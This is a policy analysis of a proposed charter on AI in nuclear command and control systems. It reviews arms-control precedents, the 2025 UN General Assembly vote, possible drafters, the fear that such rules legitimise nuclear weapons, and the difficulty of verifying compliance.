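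China has an agreement with Russia to exchange launch notices, and Pakistan has one with India. With these agreements and the Code, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised to announce at least some launches to at least one other state. Launch notices have therefore spread further among nuclear-armed states than the Code has, partly through bilateral agreements between neighbours or rivals.

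### American and Soviet rules of conduct

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement with some provisions similar to those an NC3 charter might contain. Each side promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with that system or its communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement is legally binding, has no end date and does not limit weapons.

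The agreement has worked less well in practice than its text suggests. After the training-tape alarm at NORAD in 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a worried message, so the American handling of the alarm had evidently not reassured him. The Soviet Union kept its own false alarm of September 1983 secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. The agreement's wording makes it easy for governments to stay silent, because a government that dismisses an alarm within minutes can tell itself that there was never a risk of war. It also has a strong incentive to hide the failure of its warning system.

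The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 worked much better. Through the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other, and their crews aimed guns and missile launchers at passing ships. The agreement bans such simulated attacks and requires ships to use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. Naval officers from both sides meet every year to review the incidents since the last meeting. In 1985 John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But in February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

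This agreement was easier to keep than the one of 1971 because each rule forbids something a captain can recognise, the other crew can photograph a breach, and complaints go to fellow officers who also want to avoid a collision. Britain, West Germany and France found the arrangement useful enough to sign similar agreements with Moscow in the 1980s.

A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile. They send the notices through a permanent office in each capital. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, but said it would keep sending the notices. New START expired in February 2026, and both governments were still observing the 1988 agreement that summer.

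The rule against interfering with satellites has lasted less well because negotiators put it in treaties that limited arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union included it in these treaties from 1972 onwards, since each needed its satellites to count the other's missiles. The rule had some practical effect while the treaties lasted. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos hid work on the missiles from its satellites, and the United States modified the shelters. But the rule ended with each treaty that contained it. Since New START expired, it has survived between the United States and Russia mainly in older agreements on underground nuclear tests. Crawford's Rule 11, on satellites and the high command, therefore has a considerably weaker precedent.

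Even a notice sent on time can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in Norway. Norway had informed Russia weeks before, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A charter that requires states to report AI faults must therefore specify how a report gets from a foreign ministry to the officers on duty.

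### The Montreux Document

The Montreux Document combines law with recommendations, as Crawford does. Private military companies had worked in Iraq and Afghanistan in large numbers, and many people believed that no law applied to them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together 17 states, which agreed on a text in September 2008. The first part restates states' existing legal obligations when they hire such companies, or when the companies operate or are based on their territory. The second part recommends more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before signing a contract.

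The Montreux Document takes no position on whether states should hire private military and security companies. That helped to reassure governments that disliked the industry. A charter could likewise take no position on whether states should have nuclear weapons, to reassure those that fear legitimising them. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 17 states that first supported the document. Russia was not, and the document did nothing to restrain the Wagner Group, the Russian company that later fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries.

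Participating states do not have to report what they have done, and nobody assesses them. The more practical results came through the companies. In 2010 many signed their own code, and in 2013 companies, governments and civil society groups set up an association that certifies members and handles complaints about them. Some governments then made certification or membership a condition of their contracts, which gave the companies a financial reason to comply.

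Crawford's code and the Future of Life Institute's framework contain almost nothing about suppliers, which is the part of the security-company precedent they most lack. For military AI in general, a first step is the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a voluntary guideline for companies issued in January 2026 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Leverage over NC3 suppliers would be weaker than it was over security companies, because a state may have only one or two suppliers it trusts and cannot easily threaten to leave them.

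### Declarations on military AI

Governments have so far handled military AI through broad declarations, and support for them is shrinking. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. They did not invite Russia because it had invaded Ukraine. More than 50 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the summit's call to action, which committed them to very little. It even included a warning that states that adopted AI too slowly might suffer "a military disadvantage", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

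At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 states endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which included human control over nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. Part of this decline reflects a change of government in Washington and worse relations among allies, so the format is not the only cause. But a state can withdraw from a list of principles without any immediate practical loss, whereas leaving the incidents-at-sea agreement would soon affect a navy's operations.

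At the first summit, in February 2023, the United States presented a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI. It opened the final version for endorsement that November, without the draft's sentence on nuclear weapons. States that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee important uses, to test systems throughout their lives, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Some of these promises closely resemble what a charter would need for NC3. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, count 58 endorsements by November 2024 and find that no government initiative deals solely with AI in nuclear forces.

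The declaration contains no equivalent of the Hague Code's yearly report. Endorsing states need not say which systems they tested, or even whether they have written the policies they promised. A charter could fix this with a single form on which each state lists the NC3 functions where it uses AI, the date of its last review and the office responsible. As with the Hague Code, a state that uses none could say so on a short form.

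China, Russia, the United States and most other states with advanced militaries take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but the group decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Diplomats have held the talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. Since 2023 it has worked on the elements of a possible agreement, with a deadline at the end of 2026. In the General Assembly in late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a resolution supporting this work, while Russia and the United States voted against it.

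These talks have still shaped the nuclear debate. Su and colleagues trace much of the vocabulary of human control, including its ambiguities, to them. After a decade of discussion, officials had a shared list of what an operator must be able to do, but no rule. A charter negotiated by consensus among all nine nuclear-armed states could easily take as long.

### What the lasting agreements have in common

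The obligations that states met even when relations were poor were specific and took little effort. An official can send a launch notice in a few minutes, and it protects the sender at least as much as the recipient by reducing the risk that a test is mistaken for an attack. That explains why Russia kept sending notices after it had abandoned almost everything else. General promises of restraint or responsibility never had this advantage, and it is hard to find a case in which one changed a government's actions in a crisis.

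It also helped when the people who followed the rules met each other. The annual naval meetings brought together officers who understood what a close pass at sea looks like, and they exchanged complaints about particular ships on particular days. The nearest equivalent for a charter would be an annual meeting of officers who run warning centres. Unlike diplomats at a summit, they could discuss false alarms in general terms, such as how often staff practise without AI, and leave out the details of their sensors.

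The fate of the satellite rule suggests keeping a charter separate from any treaty on numbers of weapons. Rules on NC3 would gain legal force if they were included in a successor to New START, but they would also end with that treaty, and arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have not lasted well.

These lessons come from fewer than ten agreements, and governments mostly agree to do what they are already inclined to do. The two navies, for example, wanted fewer collisions before anyone drafted a rule. The pattern may therefore show which promises are easy to make rather than which agreement designs improve states' behavior.

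The precedents offer conflicting lessons on drafting. The Hague Code's method was quick because no outside state had a veto, but it produced a text without China. That mattered less for missiles, where 93 subscribing states could claim to represent a global norm. Only nine states run their own nuclear forces, and a rule on AI in warning systems that China did not accept would leave out one of the states the others most want it to cover. The bilateral agreements included the states that the Code missed, but each covers only two countries.

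### A launch is visible and software is not

The success of launch notices depends on satellites that detect long-range launches, so other states know at once if a state fails to announce a test. A charter for AI would lack this check. If a state installed a new model in its warning centre without telling anyone, foreign governments would see no sign of the change.

| Earlier commitment | What others see if a state breaks it | Nearest commitment on AI | What others would see |
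| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce a missile launch | The launch | Announce a new AI function in NC3 | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Don't simulate attacks on ships | Guns or launchers pointing at them | Have a person approve any attack on a satellite that may serve NC3 | The attack, but not who or what approved it |
| Don't interfere with satellites | A blinded or jammed satellite | Don't corrupt another state's training data | Perhaps nothing for years |
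| Send a yearly declaration | A missing document | Declare where NC3 uses AI | A missing document, but not a false one |

The export controls used by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also do not work for software. They had successes in the early 1990s because few countries could make rocket motors and guidance systems. Argentina ended its Condor missile programme in 1990, and Libya's missile programme stalled. But by the mid-1990s, North Korea and Chinese firms were supplying what MTCR members would not. A trained AI model is a file that can be sent abroad in seconds, and capable models are available to download for free.

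States have begun to write codes for software anyway. In the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), governments agreed on voluntary guidance for commercial hacking tools. Nobody can count copies of such tools, so the guidance covers what governments do with them, such as buying, transferring or using them. It is too recent to have a track record, but the approach suits NC3. A charter could set rules for purchases, approvals and staffing, which produce contracts, signatures and rosters even when outsiders can see no trace of the program.

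The 1971 accident-measures agreement also suggests attaching a duty to the visible effects of an error. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made NORAD's displays show incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. Soviet intelligence could have noticed the engines starting but could not have seen that a faulty chip was the cause. A modern version of the agreement could read: "If a false report from an automated system leads a state to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces, it shall tell the other parties within one hour that the report was false." This wording removes the test of whether there was a risk of war, which gave governments an excuse for silence. A government would also have a selfish reason to comply, because a rival that has watched the bombers prepare for take-off may be deciding how to respond.

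## Who would draft the charter and which states would join

Nine governments have nuclear forces, and none of them voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The more than one hundred governments that voted for it have no launch procedures to change. So far, the nuclear-armed states have preferred to make their own commitments. Whoever drafts a charter must either start with them or persuade them to join later.

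### The General Assembly's 2025 resolution

Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft in July 2025 and presented it on 30 October to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico's delegate said the draft created no new process and would cost nothing, according to an automatic record of the debate, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

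The resolution is not legally binding. According to the UN's summary, its central demand is that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The demand covers whole systems, whereas Biden and Xi spoke in Lima only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A broader resolution on military AI passed the same Assembly by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, receiving 49 more votes than the nuclear one. France and the United Kingdom opposed the nuclear text but neither opposed the broader one nor abstained on it, so they evidently do not mind the UN discussing military AI in general. The United States opposed both. Its complaint about the broader text concerned a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

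France explained the vote on the nuclear resolution for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) objects that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeats the three governments' 2022 promise of human control. The Trump administration thereby endorsed a promise that the Biden administration had made.

The stated objection, that the text said too little about AI's benefits, can hardly be the whole reason three governments voted against a demand so close to their own promise. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits but voted yes, and Japan, which raised the balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. The three governments may not want the General Assembly to set rules for their nuclear forces, in which case better wording would not have won their votes.

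Russia objected more fundamentally. Its delegate argued that governments should discuss AI in nuclear command as part of strategic stability as a whole, and mainly among nuclear-armed states, because the subject is so sensitive. The delegate also called the resolution premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations. The point about definitions is fair, but states would have to discuss human involvement to agree on them, and Russia resists that discussion.

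Some supporters were unhappy with the text for other reasons. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland thought it neglected what is special about human control of nuclear weapons and left the follow-up vague. Switzerland also thought one paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". Weakening a text to attract nuclear-armed states may therefore disappoint its supporters without gaining any votes.

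Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, nevertheless consider the resolution a key platform for further talks on human control. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved. It describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

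It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on the subject again in autumn 2026. The broader resolution did lead to a meeting on military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, in the first UN gathering of its kind. On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, called for human control over them. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

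### Where the nine states stand

Six of the eight governments that voted against Mexico's draft in committee have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two were Argentina and Burundi, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Mennesson and Harjani report that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan apparently abstained.

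| State | Its own statements on AI or human control in nuclear command | Committee vote, 2025 | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Promise of 2022, repeated in 2025; Lima statement of 2024 | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | Promise of 2022, repeated in 2025 | Against | The same, in a joint statement |
| France | Promise of 2022, repeated in 2025 | Against | The same, in a joint statement |
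| China | Lima statement of 2024 | Apparently abstained | Silent the day before the vote |
| Russia | A commander's remark in 2024 that replacing people was "currently impractical" | Against | Premature, undefined, and a matter for nuclear-armed states |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit text that includes human control | Apparently abstained | Silent the day before the vote |
| India | No clear position | Apparently abstained | Silent the day before the vote |
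| Israel | No clear position | Against | Silent the day before the vote |
| North Korea | No clear position | Against | Silent the day before the vote |

The five governments in the table that said nothing about the AI text all spoke about other drafts in the committee that day. North Korea, for example, rejected paragraphs calling for its disarmament. India said it would publish a fuller version of its statement online. Their silence on the AI text is not evidence that they oppose human control or that they practise it.

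A charter would meet the same objections that these states raised to the other drafts. Pakistan's delegate called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "unequal and discriminatory" and said that Pakistan was not bound by any conclusions of the treaty's review conferences. India voted against a draft that urged it to join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and described itself as a responsible nuclear weapon state whose status is not "for others to grant". Neither country is likely to accept a charter that ranks the P5 above it.

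China opposed attempts to turn nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards, and wants each state to choose its own measures voluntarily, according to its circumstances. A charter with one reporting form for all states would set such a standard. China might accept the same form if states could leave parts of it blank, but they would probably omit the information other governments most wanted.

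China also seems wary of technology rules in general. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) complained that a certain country was using cybersecurity to suppress others. Beijing would be just as suspicious of an AI clause proposed by Washington, especially if the tests in the clause relied on American technical standards.

### Official contacts in 2026

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended in May, could have been a natural place to extend the promise on human control that three of the P5 presented to the previous conference in 2022. But the states could not agree on a final document, even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one.

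The failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference is a limited setback for a charter, because even a successful conference would have produced a text for only five of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The failure does show that a forum in which almost every government can block the result is a poor place to negotiate anything new on nuclear weapons.

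The P5 can also talk among themselves, as they have done since 2009 and were reportedly doing again in late 2026. That format suits Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states take the lead. But relations within the group are poor. In the same speech that explained their vote on AI, France, the United Kingdom and the United States accused one nuclear-weapon state of an opaque build-up and another of dangerous rhetoric in support of a war of aggression. They named neither state but clearly meant China and Russia.

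The United States and China made more visible progress between themselves. Trump and Xi's November understanding on military AI came two years after the Lima statement, under an American president from the other party. Neither has led to published procedures.

Washington also seems to prefer direct talks. Explaining other votes in November 2025, the American delegate said that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, not a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. The United States would probably respond better to a Chinese offer than to another UN text.

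### Who could hold the pen

Crawford suggests that the partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime sponsor her code, as they sponsored the early drafts of the Hague Code. The same five nuclear-armed states belong to both the regime and the Hague Code. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea belong to neither, so they would not be among the sponsors.

The regime is also poorly suited to drafting the charter in other ways. Its officials know which missile parts a country should not export, but warning centres and launch orders are outside their expertise. China, which is not a partner, would receive a text about its most secret military systems from a group that restricts trade in missile technology.

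| Drafter | Authority | Expertise in NC3 | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P5 | Over their own forces | Five of the nine systems | Bad relations; India and Pakistan reject a lower rank |
| United States and China | Over their own forces | Two systems, one of them very large | Russia and everyone else are absent |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Coordinates export controls | Some members have it, but the regime's officials deal with exports | China and Pakistan are outside |
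| General Assembly | Can recommend, on behalf of most of the world | Little | No nuclear-armed state supported its last text |
| Group led by non-nuclear states | Can invite others and host talks | Little, except in NATO states that host American bombs | Nuclear-armed states can ignore it |
| Independent experts | None | Potentially high, if retired officers take part | Governments must adopt the text later |

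Switzerland's work on the Montreux Document is a better model for the charter than the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, because the states that hired security companies helped to write the document. Non-nuclear states could write a charter quickly. They drove the negotiation of the prohibition treaty, which the UN adopted after a few months of talks, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In the 2025 debate, India, Israel and Pakistan each repeated that the treaty does not bind them, and France did so for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States.

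India and Pakistan want nuclear negotiations to take place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body of 65 states in Geneva. All nine nuclear-armed states are members, and the General Assembly is the only drafter in the table that also includes them all. But the conference decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the test-ban treaty in the 1990s. In its speech, France complained that two states had for decades blocked talks there on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Trying to write the charter there would be hopeless, though the conference would be a good place to present it once finished.

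Experts can avoid most of these quarrels over rank and membership because they don't represent governments, but a government may disregard their work if its own specialists were left out. When Russia opposed a UN group of experts on verifying disarmament, its delegate said that Russia would give no weight to material from a group without Russian experts, and that negotiators would have to start again. The same would presumably apply to a charter by Western academics. Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani specialists have to take part while the text can still be changed, because their governments will treat a finished draft as someone else's.

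The most promising order is probably for experts to draft the charter, the United States and China to adopt it in part, and other states to join later. Experts from at least six countries (the four named above, the United States, and either Britain or France) could prepare a short text. The U.S. and Chinese governments could then adopt the parts they already agree on, without claiming to have written rules for everyone. Russia might resent a text launched by its two main rivals, so they would need to consult Russia before any announcement. A joint launch by all three looks harder, because China told the committee that grouping it with the United States and Russia as the "three states with the largest nuclear arsenals" departs from the international consensus.

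The General Assembly would act last, welcoming the text and inviting other states to support it. The wider membership has a practical role because rules on nuclear command affect more than the nine nuclear-armed states. Denmark hosts an American warning radar in Greenland. Norway sent the launch notice that failed to reach Russian radar crews in 1995. A hacker could disable a warning network from any country, so the prohibition on attacking nuclear command should apply to every state that joins.

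### Texts that experts have already prepared

The drafters could build on the brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, which came out of three years of meetings among experts from all P5 countries. Russia and China are therefore more likely to accept it than a purely Western draft, although the two organisations, not the participants' governments, are responsible for the text. The brief's political declaration could open the charter, and its section on offensive AI could form a separate chapter.

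A second useful source is *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of views in the five countries. It sets out where they agree and disagree, and separates multilateral proposals from bilateral ones. A drafter could begin with the points of agreement and leave the disputed ones for later talks. Positions have changed since the study, notably with the Lima statement, so the experts would have to repeat it before relying on its findings.

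*Advancing human control of military AI*, a September 2026 Brookings paper written jointly by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps that the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. This subject is wider than nuclear command, which may help, because officials who cannot discuss a launch system may still be free to discuss what any military AI should never do. Any limits they agreed on would also cover intelligence and planning software.

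Kimball's proposed talks on automated "firebreaks" could supply another clause. Crawford's code has the most complete list of rules, and its commentary format would suit a text that states must interpret for very different systems. No one has yet merged these pieces, and an editor who tried would soon find contradictions. For instance, Crawford wants to keep NC3 technology from spreading, while the brief calls for international standards for testing it.

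South Asia is the main region missing, because the dialogue behind the brief was for the P5. India and Pakistan have some agreed language of their own, including a 2007 agreement to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. The experts could extend that agreement to cover false alarms from automated systems. Retired Indian and Pakistani commanders have signed the same European statement on nuclear safeguards, so people with the right experience are willing to appear together.

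### Is AI an easier subject than the weapons?

Perry World House, writing in November 2026, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear matters or on other uses of AI. Its reason is that worry about AI has produced some cooperation outside the traditional arms-control format, while the old treaties are failing and nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and in March President Macron announced an increase in France's arsenal.

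Perry World House argues that an agreement could last even though AI changes fast, because military organisations adopt technology slowly and rules should keep pace with what armies actually use. Another common concern is that private companies develop most of the technology, but this also helps because their standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement can refer to these without exposing a secret programme.

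The reply about slow adoption is convincing for equipment inside nuclear command, but weaker for general-purpose models outside it, which an intelligence analyst can start using the day the department buys them. Public testing standards would help more with these models, since companies sell the same products to everyone else.

Canfil's *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites it for one obstacle, governments' desire to keep their options open while they are still working out how to use a technology. Governments also often cannot tell how much their rivals will gain from it.

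An invented example shows why waiting can be rational even for a government that expects to gain from a rule. Suppose it is considering a permanent ban on AI-generated strike options. Binding its rival is worth 4 points. There is a 30 per cent chance that the technology will prove so useful that giving it up costs 10 points. The average value of signing now is:

4 − (0.3 × 10) = 1

If the government waits until it knows, and signs only if the technology turns out to be of little use, the average value is:

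0.7 × 4 = 2.8

Signing now remains the better choice if the chance that the rival will still sign later is below 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36 per cent. Above that, the government should wait. Its rival may be making the same calculation, and by the time both know how useful the technology is, each may have systems it doesn't want to give up.

A right to withdraw changes this result, because the government can sign now and leave later if the technology proves valuable. It gets the 2.8 points without having to rely on its rival to wait. The rival can leave too, so its promise is worth somewhat less than 4. Even so, the benefit of being able to leave is a reason to begin with a voluntary code or an annex that states review every few years, since a permanent treaty would give them the strongest reason to delay signing.

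The problem affects some rules more than others. Governments have worked with warning sensors for more than sixty years and know the value of a second independent source. They also know what they would give up by promising never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But they don't know how well AI that advises a leader in a crisis will work, or how much a rival relies on it. Perry World House is therefore probably right about rules on independent warning and human authority, while Canfil's trap is more likely to delay limits on decision support.

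The record so far fits both views. Governments have disavowed AI systems that could launch nuclear weapons on their own, but they have made no formal commitment. Almost no one was planning to build such a system, and Perry World House notes that disavowing it was relatively easy for governments. The agreements reached since 2024 show that leaders are willing to talk about AI, but they are weak evidence that governments would accept a limit on something they want. A better test would be whether they accept a small rule with a drawback, such as showing officers the raw report from each sensor even when this slows an AI-assisted assessment.

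### Whether a charter would legitimise nuclear weapons

Some governments and disarmament advocates fear that rules for operating nuclear weapons safely would make them look acceptable. A state that followed the charter could call itself responsible and treat its duty to disarm as less urgent. In the 2025 debate on another draft, Equatorial Guinea objected to any distinction between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear weapon states and said that no nuclear weapons were responsible or acceptable.

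The objection is also practical, because diplomats have limited time and governments can use one negotiation as an excuse to avoid another. Egypt voted for the proposed expert group on verifying disarmament but warned that it might become a pretext for delay. A long argument over what "human control" means could be used the same way.

The best reply is that the states most strongly opposed to nuclear weapons also support human control over them. Mexico, a party to the prohibition treaty, wrote the 2025 resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. A year later, all the parties to the prohibition treaty called for human control. These governments evidently see no contradiction between wanting the weapons eliminated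 and wanting people to control them until then. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, described Mexico's resolution as important.

The parties to the prohibition treaty, though, demanded restraint from nuclear-armed states as outsiders and gave up nothing by doing so. A charter would make those states authors of their own rules, and some would quote it in speeches about their good conduct. The drafters can limit the damage by including a sentence such as: "Nothing in this charter makes the possession, threat or use of nuclear weapons lawful or delays any obligation to disarm." They should also leave out the word "responsible", which adds nothing to any duty and would be repeated in those speeches.

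That sentence might reduce support for the charter. India and Pakistan do not accept that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds them to disarm, but the words "any obligation" commit them to nothing new. France, the United Kingdom and the United States accept that treaty's article on disarmament and reject only the prohibition treaty, but they might object to the reference to lawfulness. The drafters could then replace "makes" with "affects whether", which would take no position on a question lawyers have argued over for decades.

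An accidental launch would also harm people in countries without nuclear weapons, so they have a strong interest in better safeguards now, even if disarmament negotiations take another fifty years. That interest outweighs the risk of flattering the nine nuclear-armed governments, provided that the charter stays short and does not replace talks on reducing arsenals.

### Joining without signing together

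Status also affects how states could join. South Korea and Japan would not want North Korea to sign the charter as an equal of the United States. Israel could not sign as a nuclear-armed state without admitting that it is one. India would refuse to be placed in a lower category than China.

Under parallel declarations, each leader would issue the same text as national policy, on the same day or later, without a joint signing. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the autumn of 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. Each could see the other's announcement before going further. The method was fast, but the two sides had no agreed way to settle doubts about what either had done.

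A rule that begins "Any state that has nuclear weapons shall" could also attract support from states with and without them, and a state could endorse it without revealing which group it belonged to. Israel could do so, but it voted against Mexico's resolution in 2025 and has shown no interest in a similar text.

Judging by their statements, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China would probably be the first to support a rule on human control, and Pakistan might plausibly join them. Most of these states have already promised to keep humans in control, so their support would at first change little in practice. The charter would achieve more by adding rules they have not yet accepted, such as testing how often two warning sources are wrong at the same time. Russia would want definitions and would want the subject included in wider talks on strategic stability. India has not indicated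 what it would want beyond equal treatment, and its decision would strongly influence Pakistan's.

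## How compliance could be checked and enforced

Suppose Russia and the United States both accepted the rule that two warning sources must share no sensors, processing software or training data. To confirm Russia was complying, an American inspector would have to find out which sensors feed each source's software, examine the software's training data and run test cases through it. The inspector would then know which harmless objects the Russian software mistakes for missiles and which real missiles it overlooks. The United States could use that knowledge to deceive the system in a war, so Russia would refuse the inspection, and the United States would refuse a Russian inspection for the same reason.

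Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, by allowing inspections. But in their model of two states, an agreement needs enough openness to make cheating too risky, and not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. Without the trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because states could increase monitoring until it deterred cheating.

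Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, partly because such limits would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal weaknesses in its forces. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

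On their account, the trade-off is worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets. AI in NC3 has all four traits. It is also harder to detect than anything in their model, which assumes that everyone finds out once a state has successfully armed. A forbidden program in a warning centre might never be discovered.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to advanced AI in general and finds that the problem makes itself worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which inspectors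 would have had to check. For AI, Daley examines an agreement to monitor the computing power that developers use to train the largest models. Such monitoring would do little to check compliance in NC3, because a program that sorts missile tracks almost certainly needs far less computing power than a leading language model.

### Which rules states would keep unwatched

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will keep a rule if the chance of detection (p) times the penalty (L) exceeds the gain from breaking it (G):

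p × L > G, or L > G ÷ p

To deter a breach that has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than twice the gain. It must be more than 20 times the gain if the chance is 5 per cent, and more than 100 times if it is 1 per cent. The chance of detection grows the longer a breach continues, so a 5 per cent chance each year becomes about 40 per cent over ten years. A penalty of a little over 2.5 times the gain would then deter a state that gained only once, for instance by skipping an expensive test.

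Detection also has to lead to a penalty. A government that publishes its evidence may reveal its source, and a source inside a rival's warning centre is more valuable to it than a public accusation. If governments stayed silent about half of the violations they detected, a 5 per cent chance of detection would mean only a 2.5 per cent chance of a penalty, and the penalty would have to be more than 40 times the gain to deter cheating.

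Large penalties for breaking the charter are hard to imagine. The obvious punishment is to stop cooperating, but a state that closed a hotline or withheld launch notices would increase its own risk of an accidental war. Trade sanctions would hurt more, though few governments would impose them on a rival whose officers had relied on an untested program.

The gain is easier to influence than the penalty, because many breaches also endanger the state that commits them. Suppose a shortcut in testing is worth 10 points to a government, but the added risk of an accident offsets 8 of them. The net gain is 2, so at a 5 per cent chance of detection the penalty has to exceed 40 points, compared with 200 if the shortcut were safe. If the expected harm to the government from the added risk exceeds 10 points, it has no reason to break the rule even with no chance of detection.

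| Clause | What a state might gain by breaking it secretly | Would it comply unwatched? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine may launch | Retaliation survives the loss of the leaders | Most would; a leader who fears his own generals might not |
| Confirm warnings from an independent source | Money and several minutes | Probably in peacetime; less surely in a crisis |
| Test every new version and practise without AI | Money and staff time | The government has good reason to; the managers of a late programme do not |
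| No AI-generated strike options in a crisis | Speed | Doubtful if a rival seems faster |
| Report a false alarm within an hour | It avoids embarrassment | Mainly when others have seen its forces move |
| Leave other states' NC3 alone | A military advantage | Not reliably |

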